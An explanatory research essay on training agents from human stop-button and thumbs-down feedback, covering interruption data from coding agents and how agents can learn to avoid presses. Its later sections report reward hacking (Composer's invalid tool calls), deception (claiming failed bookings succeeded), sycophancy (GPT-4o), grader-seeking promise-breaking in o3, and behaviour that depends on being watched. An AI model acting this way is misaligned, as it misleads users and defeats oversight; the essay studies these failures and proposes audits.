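Even a perfect EEG decoder would remove only some of the delay. If the cart's supervisor saw the wrong steer at once but decided to wait, their brain might show an error response long before they pressed. If they noticed nothing until the cart reached the line, the brain signal would also come late. So EEG may be more useful for studying delays than for teaching agents, because it could help distinguish people who waited from people who hadn't noticed.

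### An experiment with planted mistakes

To find out how much delay matters with real supervisors, an experimenter would need to know when each mistake happened. The simplest way is to have a program make the cart steer wrongly at chosen moments, with some errors obvious at once and others growing slowly. In some runs, the cart should recover by itself, so that waiting is sometimes the right decision.

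Several dozen people would supervise the cart with a stop button. Half would be told to press at the first sign of trouble, and half to press only when they thought the cart wouldn't recover. Comparing the groups would show how much of the delay comes from waiting to see whether the cart recovers. A button that only stops the cart is better here than a takeover, because a late takeover also starts from a worse position, which would be hard to separate from the effect of bad timing.

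The experimenter would then train identical carts on the same presses, changing only which action gets the blame:

- the action at the moment of the press
- the actions that TAMER's delay formula picks out
- the actions that LfDI picks out with the supervisor's rough labels
- the planted mistake itself

The difference in performance between the first cart and the last is the full effect of mistimed presses. If the third cart performed nearly as well as the last, four rough labels would be enough. If the second did too, nobody would need to ask for labels.

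Some runs should contain false warnings, such as a slight wobble with no wrong steer after it, so that the experiment includes early presses. The experimenter should also give each cart the same number of presses, since people who press at the first sign of trouble will press more often.

The experiment would need more than one kind of learner, because simulations suggest that the harm from delay depends heavily on the learning method. Very late presses ruined RLIF in Pronovost and colleagues' tests but did not harm RIFT. Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, which cover about 200,000 steps, would be an easy place to try out the analysis. Nobody planted the mistakes in them, though, so they show when people stepped in but not how late.

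## What a press means when people stop agents for many reasons

Methods for handling late and early presses are designed to identify the action the person objected to, so they depend on there being a faulty action. Suppose the cart's supervisor halts it because the customer has just cancelled the delivery. The cart has done nothing wrong, but TAMER would still lower its predictions for the last step or two, and RLIF would still give the last step a penalty of −1.

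A learner can average out presses made when the agent has done nothing wrong if they are rare, but if they are common, it will spend much of its training unlearning good behaviour.

### Sophie's Kitchen

People use a feedback signal for purposes its designers never intended, even when the instructions are clear. In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another, which could produce about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty of −1.

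Sophie learned by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.75. Trainers could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1, and Sophie kept moving while they did. According to the instructions, these messages were feedback, and trainers could not tell Sophie what to do. Each trainer earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one trainer taught Sophie the task.

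Trainers could also click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The learning algorithm treated every message as an ordinary reward, but the researchers recorded the clicks to find out what people meant. If the messages had been feedback on past actions, they should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the trainers, fewer than half did.

The clearest cases involved an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving it there achieved nothing, so praise for it could only mean that Sophie should use it next. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such praise, and some said in interviews that they were trying to point out the next object. The algorithm credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just put down the spoon at the wrong moment, praise meant to draw attention to the bowl would have made that mistake more likely.

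Like TAMER's trainers, Sophie's praised much more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. The robot's appearance may matter too. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) had people critique a robot's movements and found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback shifted with how cute they thought it was. People who are reluctant to criticise will let some errors pass, so a mistake button may record fewer errors than they noticed.

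The trainers' habits also changed during the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it would if people mainly commented on changes from an agent's usual behaviour. Instead it became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many trainers were giving about one reward per action. Several said they had realised that their feedback was working even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. This suggests that how people use a button depends partly on what they think it does.

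### An agent that undoes its last action

The researchers then changed Sophie so that criticism had a visible effect. After a negative reward, Sophie's next action reversed the last one where possible, for example by putting down something it had just picked up. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback is about both the past and what the agent should do next. An ordinary Q-learning agent uses it only as feedback about the past, lowering its estimate of the action's value but carrying on from wherever the action left it.

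According to the website CogSci Summaries, trainers felt less ignored by the version with undo, and Sophie learned faster. One likely reason for the faster learning is that undo returns the agent to the choice it got wrong, so it can try another option at once. In a separate version, trainers could direct a reward at Sophie instead of at the kitchen in general. CogSci Summaries reports that this evened out praise and criticism. That supports the idea that some of the earlier praise was encouragement and had little to do with the last action.

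Undo is a good response to a mistake but a poor one to most other reasons for stopping an agent. If someone stops a coding agent because it is taking too long, reversing its last edit wastes more of their time. If they stop it because they have what they need, reversing the edit may destroy what they wanted.

### Why people interrupt Claude Code

Coding agents offer far more data on such cases than a simulated kitchen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 occasions when people interrupted Claude Code. These were the most common reasons:

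| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing code | 7% |
| To change the requirements in the middle of the task | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of the interruptions, and none of them implies that Claude made a mistake. If the figures are right, at most about 81% of the interruptions marked an error.

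The true share could be much lower. The largest group includes both telling Claude that it has edited the wrong file and telling it something about the project that nobody had mentioned before. Only the first clearly responds to an error. Slowness is a fair complaint, but often no single action causes it. The list also leaves out 32% of the interruptions, because it covers only common reasons. If half of the largest group were real errors and nothing else was, the share would be 16%. An Advise agent, which needs an estimate of how often a press is correct, couldn't get a usable one from this table.

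Claude itself assigned the reasons. It read each interruption along with the rest of the session and grouped similar reasons, and the researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. They couldn't read the sessions to check its work because of privacy, but they validated its classifications against internal data where possible. A model that reads a log can also only infer a reason from what the user typed, so it can't infer one when someone presses Escape and walks away without typing anything.

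### More interruptions from experienced users

People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.) A learner that counted interruptions as errors would assign Claude nearly twice the error rate when it works for more experienced users.

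Anthropic has a more plausible explanation. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so a new user can refuse a bad action before it happens and has little need to interrupt. With experience, people increasingly switch these requests off and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs to change. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. An experienced user may therefore interrupt to make the same objection that a beginner would make by refusing permission.

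Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway, and they may have become quicker to notice trouble. The explanation matters for a learner because harder tasks would produce more real errors, while the switch away from approvals would only change how people report them.

Interruption rates can also fall as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session dropped from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So the number of presses depends on the agent, its users and the product's settings.

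### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Outside researchers can't examine Anthropic's data, but they can study sessions that developers have chosen to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 such sessions with several coding agents, containing more than 229,000 user prompts. The collection first appeared in April 2026 and had more than tripled in size by September.

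In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for new users in Anthropic's data. They pushed back far more often after the agent had finished, in 45.7% of turns. The April release had similar proportions, about 5% and 41%.

Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort this pushback into three categories:

- A correction redirects the agent, for instance by pointing out a factual error, supplying missing context or changing the requirements.
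- A rejection refuses or reverts the work without saying what would be better.
- A failure report says that the result doesn't work.

A failure report is good evidence of an error if the user is right about the failure. A correction is much weaker evidence, because users also correct an agent when they have changed their minds. The largest group in Anthropic's table also doesn't clearly separate agent errors from changes of mind.

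The labels are also rough. On 100 prompts that two people had labelled and discussed, the model chose the right category for 67 and correctly judged whether the prompt was pushback for 79. The two people had agreed with each other on 89% and 94% of prompts, respectively. The model's instructions were to favour pushback when a doubtful prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "undo", which may have inflated the total. The developers were early adopters who worked on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

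The model did not label the interruptions, so the collection shows how often people press stop but gives no breakdown of their reasons. The reason is clear in some individual cases. One user pressed stop because the agent had made an error. The user had asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

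The timing of other interruptions suggests a different reason. In planning mode, Claude Code prepares a plan before it changes any files. The command that ends this mode makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often step in just as the agent is about to move from planning to execution. The user may dislike the plan, or may only want to adjust it before work begins. A learner that blamed the latest action, as RLIF does, would penalise the agent for presenting its plan at the point when changing direction takes the least work.

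### How often does pushback point to a fault in the agent?

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the causes of pushback, using 20,574 sessions from an earlier version of SWE-chat and another collection. A language model identified 29,896 episodes in which an agent seemed to have failed a developer. The same model then checked each one against the conversation and kept 16,118 (53.9%).

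The researchers had found two common problems with the original claims. The model sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't complained about, and it sometimes attributed faults to the agent based on files or results that were missing from the log. This is a reason for caution about any figure from a single pass by a model, although Anthropic's task differed because every case in its sample began with a real interruption.

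In the episodes that survived, the most common cause, at 36%, was that the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. In 15%, the developer's own request had been vague or incomplete. For example, one developer wanted numbered pages but asked only for pagination, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The agent's choice was reasonable, and penalising it would be the same mistake as penalising the shopping agent for its choice of toothpaste.

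In another 27%, the cause was not clear from the log. For faulty code, it was unclear in about half of cases. Better models alone won't solve this problem, because some of the necessary information was never in the log, and two human experts who labelled a sample gave the same causes only 65% of the time. These percentages also can't show how many presses are mistaken, because Tang and colleagues had already removed the cases in which they found no breakdown between developer and agent.

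### Requests that depend on what the agent does

A user's objection may also make sense only as a response to one agent's actions. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions to replay the sessions with other agents. For each session, a language model listed what the user wanted, how they would judge it and what had led them to ask for it.

Of the 491 things that users wanted, 291 came with a condition. Most conditions only required earlier work to be finished, such as writing a feature before testing it. Others depended on an event, such as a review that suggested a further change. A user who speaks up when a condition is met may be taking the next step in a plan or reacting to something new, and in either case the agent's previous action may have been correct.

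Kim and colleagues sorted users' reactions more finely than Baumann and colleagues did, into corrections, objections, questions about what the agent had done, reversions of its work and repeated requests. They had no category for failure reports, and they recorded changes of mind separately, as wants that the user dropped or replaced. They give no rate for any of these reactions. They couldn't have calculated a meaningful overall rate of pushback, because they used only sessions in which the user pushed back at least once.

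Its experiments do offer some evidence that pushback is worth learning from. The researchers replayed each session with one agent told to avoid the actions the real user had pushed back on and another told to repeat them. They scored the agents on how many of the user's goals they met and how few messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions won 52 sessions and lost 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half a win.

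If most pushback had been unrelated to the agent's behaviour, avoiding the actions that drew it should not have helped. However, the simulated users came from the same recordings as the list of actions to avoid, which makes the test partly circular. With three simulators of other designs, the advantage was too small to be statistically significant. The model that drew up the list had also read each session to the end. It could therefore leave out pushback that had no bad consequences for the user, which a learner can't do when it has just received a press.

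### What silence means

Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, but acknowledge that some may have been dissatisfied without saying so. The SWE-chat figures suggest that this assumption would be especially bad for a stop button. Users interrupted 4.5 of every 100 turns and pushed back after 45.7, so nearly half of the 95.5 uninterrupted turns still drew an objection. A learner that could detect only the stop button would count those turns as approved.

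Some objections never appear in the conversation. Before saving the finished code, users in SWE-chat deleted about 30% of the lines their agents had written. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix small errors themselves without mentioning them.

A learner can still get information from silence if it accounts for the person's habits. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats feedback as communication that depends on the trainer's strategy. Some trainers mostly praise right actions and say nothing about wrong ones, so their silence suggests a mistake. Others mostly criticise wrong actions and say nothing about right ones, so their silence suggests that the action was right.

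Let p be the probability that an action was right before the learner takes the trainer's response into account. If the trainer is silent after a share s₁ of right actions and a share s₂ of wrong ones, then

P(right | silence) = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂)

Suppose a trainer is silent after 90% of right actions and 30% of wrong ones. If the learner starts with a 50% probability that an action was right, silence raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the trainer is instead silent after 30% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability to 25%. If the trainer is equally likely to be silent in both cases, silence carries no information. TAMER and COACH make no update when nobody presses, which in effect treats every trainer's silence as uninformative.

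One of Loftin and colleagues' two algorithms estimates the trainer's strategy during training by looking for the combination of strategy and desired behaviour that best explains the feedback so far. In their user studies, people used a variety of strategies, and both algorithms learned a simple task faster than methods that treated feedback as a number. In that task, the agent's choices did not affect which situations it faced next, so trainers could judge each action separately.

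Like Advise's formula, the silence formula overcounts evidence that isn't independent. If the cart's supervisor is looking at their phone, four silent steps give the cart no information, but treating them as independent could raise a 50% guess to almost 99%.

Presses also become less reliable signs of a mistake as an agent improves, just as the EEG decoder's alarms do. Suppose a trainer presses after 70% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones. If half of the agent's actions are wrong, 87.5% of the presses follow a wrong action, but if only 5% of its actions are wrong, that share falls to 27%. A designer who measured the reliability of presses early in training would therefore trust them too much later.

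### Correcting unreliable feedback

A learning agent seldom has information about how reliable its feedback is, but it could estimate this as it learns. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) present REPaIR ("Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources"), a method for agents that receive both ordinary rewards and feedback from a person or another source. REPaIR estimates over time how the feedback needs to be corrected. They tested it in simulation and on a physical robot. Adding REPaIR to other algorithms matched or improved their expected performance when they had no exact information about the quality of the feedback.

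REPaIR suits a person who is trying to mark errors and sometimes gets it wrong, but it is less suitable for someone who presses for another good reason. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, and a user stops it because it is adding features nobody asked for. The tests still pass, so a learner that corrects feedback by comparing it with reward may discount a valid complaint. If the user stops the agent because the requirements have changed, the reward is out of date and the press is the more accurate signal.

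A learner shouldn't dismiss a press as noise just because the agent made no error. A press is evidence about the pace the person wants if they stopped the agent for being too slow, and about their goal if they stopped it because their requirements changed. Only a few presses, such as those from people who already have enough help, should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

### Data that would show how often a press marks an error

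None of these studies measures the share of presses that mark an error. A study could do so by asking people immediately after a press, while they still remember why they made it. The question should be optional, unlike Tesla's, and appear after only a small share of presses. The answers should keep apart the reasons that existing categories combine:

- The agent did something wrong, given what it had been told.
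- The agent lacked information that the user had not provided.
- The agent was too slow or was doing too much.
- The user changed their mind.
- The user had enough help or wanted to take over.

Users can be wrong about the first of these, so two experienced developers should also review each session up to the press, without seeing the user's answer. They would decide whether the agent had made an error and, if so, at which action. Comparing their verdicts with the user's answer would separate presses that marked real errors from those based on a misunderstanding. The reviewers would need the project's files and test results as well as the conversation log, because the cause of a failure often isn't clear from the log alone.

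A random sample of about 1,100 presses would be enough to estimate the overall share to within three percentage points. Estimating it separately for beginners and experts would take about that many from each group, and would show whether experts interrupt more because they see more errors or because they have stopped approving each action in advance. SWE-chat should already contain several thousand interruptions that reviewers could start with, though it is too late to ask most of the users what they meant.

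The reviewers should also examine a random sample of turns without a press. Otherwise the study could show how often a press marks an error, but not how many errors pass without one. A learner needs both figures to interpret the absence of a press.

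## Whether the agent learns to avoid the mistake or to avoid the press

Training an agent on button presses can change the share of its mistakes that lead to a press. The agent isn't penalized for mistakes that nobody notices, so training can teach it either to make fewer mistakes or to make mistakes that people are less likely to notice.

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks and makes a mistake in a fraction m of them. The supervisor presses the button in a fraction d of the tasks with a mistake and a fraction f of the tasks without one. The expected number of presses is

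N · [m·d + (1 − m)·f]

The designer wants m to fall, but training rewards anything that lowers the total. The agent could also attempt fewer tasks, which lowers N, or make its mistakes harder to notice, which lowers d.

Here are three versions of the delivery cart, with a supervisor who never presses without reason:

| Cart | Deliveries | Deliveries with a line crossing | Share the supervisor notices | Presses |
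|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Careful | 100 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Drifting | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The careful cart has learned to steer. The drifting cart crosses the line as often as before, but it slides over slowly instead of swerving, so the supervisor misses most of the crossings. RLIF, which penalises only takeovers, would score the two carts about equally. If swerves lead to more presses than slow drifts, trial and error will favour drifting, even if the cart has no model of its supervisor.

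A cart that drove as badly as ever but made only 25 deliveries would also get four presses. The simulated moon lander avoided presses in a similar way, by never landing. Another cart might halt before every turn and ask what to do. None of these carts tampers with its button, the danger safe interruptibility addresses.

### Cursor Tab and the option of doing nothing

Doing less is sometimes what people want. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. As Jain and two colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company trains the model on these responses. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

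0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions that people rejected. That is a good result for a feature that interrupts people's typing, though an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug.

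### Training Composer on user reactions

Cursor uses a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from their interactions with it.
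2. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

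When different groups of users were given different versions, the improved Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

The first two figures are encouraging, but they measure people's reactions. An edit can stay in the codebase because it is right or because nobody has found the bug in it yet. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor uses similar measures to test the software around its models. They check how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, which at least gives users time to find some of the bugs. They also have a language model read users' replies, and they count a lack of complaint as approval when they treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job.

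Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which are the model's requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

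Discarding an example has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. With Tab's simplified numbers, an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, so a model scores higher if the pipeline discards the example. Tab should make no suggestion in that situation, because a programmer who sees none just keeps typing, whereas Composer's users had asked for something and didn't get it.

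In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to keep the rate stable.

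### Do real users expose these failures?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live reactions gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so their reactions to each attempt to cheat alert developers to a problem.

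Jackson and colleagues' second example doesn't support this very well. The reward that was supposed to reflect what users wanted had encouraged Composer to ask too many questions, and Cursor discovered this by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but it is uncertain whether it does.

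The argument works best for faults that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour may be long enough to find a page that won't load, but a security hole could go unnoticed for months.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

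In another task, the model played a therapist, and some users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from context and encourage them, while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiment shows how a failure could escape bug reports like Cursor's, since 98% of users would have nothing to complain about. It doesn't measure how common these weaknesses are among real people, because the researchers built them into the simulated users.

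*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people as evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on a learned imitation of people's judgements. For a programming task, the study instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the quick checks that people make. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. Training the model raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards.

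These figures may be too high. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In a companion experiment with questions about long stories, the training program had cut most of the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answers. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved the original model. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that the program had also cut short roughly 30% of the programming problems. They still accept that training on user feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people.

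### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

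A thumbs-down is a mistake button, and OpenAI says a press usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model can get fewer thumbs-downs by agreeing with people when it should correct them. OpenAI believes that the changes in a GPT‑4o update, including the use of these ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

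The episode is a useful test of Cursor's argument because OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of real users before the launch. They seemed to like it, and the results of the standard tests looked good too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it gave more weight to the users' reaction.

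OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from its monitoring, which included user feedback, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. Real use helped expose the failure, but only after the update had reached everyone. The earlier trial with real users had wrongly favored the update.

### Models that side with their grader

A model could also learn the general strategy of working out what its grader rewards. The grader is the program that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

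In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these two possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leaders. The researchers don't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

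They applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
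|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A late version of the model would have looked very trustworthy when it believed its grader wanted honesty, but its honesty depended heavily on that belief. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training. When the conflict in the documents was instead between users and OpenAI's leaders, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that late versions of the model have simply become more inclined to follow any instruction they read about.

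The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still sided with the grader in most of the tests. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

The graders in this study were programs, so the results don't show that a person's presses would have the same effect. But an agent trained on button presses could pass every supervised test in the same way, by learning when its supervisor presses the button. Researchers could test a language model agent for this with documents about what its supervisor objects to.

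### Audits of behaviour that drew no press

To find out whether an agent is making fewer mistakes or only getting fewer presses, someone has to look for mistakes where nobody pressed a button. The careful and drifting carts each made 96 deliveries without a press. The careful cart crossed the line in one of its deliveries, and the drifting cart crossed it in 16. If reviewers checked a random 50 of each cart's 96 deliveries, they would expect to find about 0.5 crossings for the careful cart and about 8 for the drifting one, so even a small audit would probably expose the drifting cart.

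The reviewers need better information than the supervisor had, or they will miss the same mistakes. For the cart, they could use a sensor that records its distance from the line, and for the booking agent, the tool's log. Wen and colleagues checked programs against an average of 34 tests per problem, far more than their evaluators wrote for themselves.

An audit should also count how much work the agent completes and how often it asks for help:

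| What the agent learned | Presses | Mistakes per attempted task | Tasks completed | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make fewer mistakes | Fall | Fall | Steady or rising | Steady |
| To make mistakes that are harder to notice | Fall | Steady or rising | Steady | Steady |
| To attempt less | Fall | Steady | Fall | Steady |
| To ask instead of acting | Fall | Steady or falling | Steady or falling | Rise |

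Real agents may do several of these at once. An agent might also attempt only easy tasks, which would lower its mistake rate without making it more skilful, so auditors should compare tasks of similar difficulty.

If supervisors start to miss more mistakes, the cause may be a change in the supervisors. For example, they may stop paying attention after watching a hundred good deliveries. Cursor notes that whether someone accepts an agent's code depends on their threshold as well as on how well the code fits their intent. An experimenter could control for such changes by showing new supervisors recordings of mistakes from before and after training, in random order and without saying which is which. If they missed more of the later mistakes, the mistakes themselves would have become harder to notice.

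The audit's results should not go back into training as a reward, because the agent could then learn to avoid whatever the auditors look for. Automating the audit wouldn't remove this danger. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem with a program that had learned from a person when to block an agent. If an audit finds a fault in the reward, engineers can repair the reward and then check the result on new audit cases.

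Audits of supervised runs could still miss an agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to press the button. To check for this, the experimenter could record some runs in a safe area with the supervisor visibly absent and compare the mistakes with those in supervised runs. If the agent made more mistakes when the supervisor was absent, that would suggest its good behaviour depended on the button. The experimenter would still need to audit the supervised runs, because the drifting cart drives the same way whether or not anyone is there and would pass this test.

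## Whether the agent can learn why it was stopped

An agent can make fewer mistakes on every trip an auditor checks and still be wrong about what its supervisor objected to. Suppose the supervisor stops the delivery cart while it is driving fast, close to the kerb, on the wrong road and with the wrong parcel. If exactly one of these is the reason, the button press is equally consistent with all four.

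### Four explanations for one press

The cart needs further trips on which the explanations predict different responses. Two are enough if the supervisor always presses when the reason is present and never presses otherwise:

| Real reason | Fast, near the kerb, right road, right parcel | Fast, away from the kerb, wrong road, right parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Press | Press |
| Kerb | Press | Silence |
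| Road | Silence | Press |
| Parcel | Silence | Silence |

Each reason produces a different pair of responses, so only one explanation fits the responses. The task gets harder if the supervisor might object to a combination of features, such as driving fast near the kerb. Four features can form 15 combinations, counting single features, so the cart needs at least four well-chosen trips.

The cart may never happen to make a trip with only one of the possible faults. If it speeds up only on roads where it also drives close to the kerb, it can't tell which of the two was the problem. It could make such trips on purpose, but that would mean carrying the wrong parcels or driving close to the kerb to see whether anyone objects.

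Supervisors also sometimes fail to press the button when they should. Suppose this one misses 20% of the trips that deserve a press, and doesn't press the button on either trip in the table. The parcel is still the most likely reason, at only 69%, followed by the kerb and the road at 14% each and speed at 3%. If the supervisor had said "wrong parcel" when pressing the button, the cart would have needed no further trips to learn why it was stopped.

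A cart that infers the wrong reason for a stop will reduce some harmless behavior without reducing the harmful behavior. If it attributes the stop to its speed when the problem was the parcel, it will drive slowly even on empty roads and keep delivering the wrong parcels. Further presses can correct it while the supervisor is there, but after the supervisor leaves, it will repeat the error on every new street.

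### Marking what matters in the scene

One remedy is to let the person point out what matters. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called EXPAND, in which a trainer watches replays of an agent's behaviour and marks both whether actions were good or bad and which objects mattered for the decision. If a car should have braked, the trainer could mark the stop sign without knowing how to drive well.

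The program then makes several copies of the scene, blurring everything the trainer didn't mark. It applies the trainer's verdict to the copies too, so one mark produces several training examples. It also penalises the agent for valuing actions differently in the original and the copies, using the average of

‖Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)‖

over all actions a and all blurred copies fᵢ(s) of the scene s. If blurring the shop fronts changes the cart's estimate for driving on, this penalty pulls the two estimates together, and the shop fronts gradually lose their influence.

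One of the five test tasks, Pixel-Taxi, tests whether the agent has learned a wrong reason. A taxi has to collect the correct passenger from several coloured dots and drive to a destination. The passengers change places before every attempt, so an agent that has only memorised where to stop will fail. With a simulated trainer, EXPAND learned to play Pixel-Taxi and Pong almost perfectly with 35% less experience and feedback than methods that used only good and bad marks. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the explanations made no difference.

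The benefit also depended on how the learner used the markings. Guan and colleagues tried penalising an agent whenever its attention didn't match the marked areas, but the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Blurring the whole scene, regardless of the markings, didn't help either.

Pointing only works for things that appear in the picture. The supervisor could mark the kerb, but couldn't mark "too fast". Even if the kerb is marked, the agent can't tell from the mark alone whether the cart was too close to it or should have been driving more slowly beside it.

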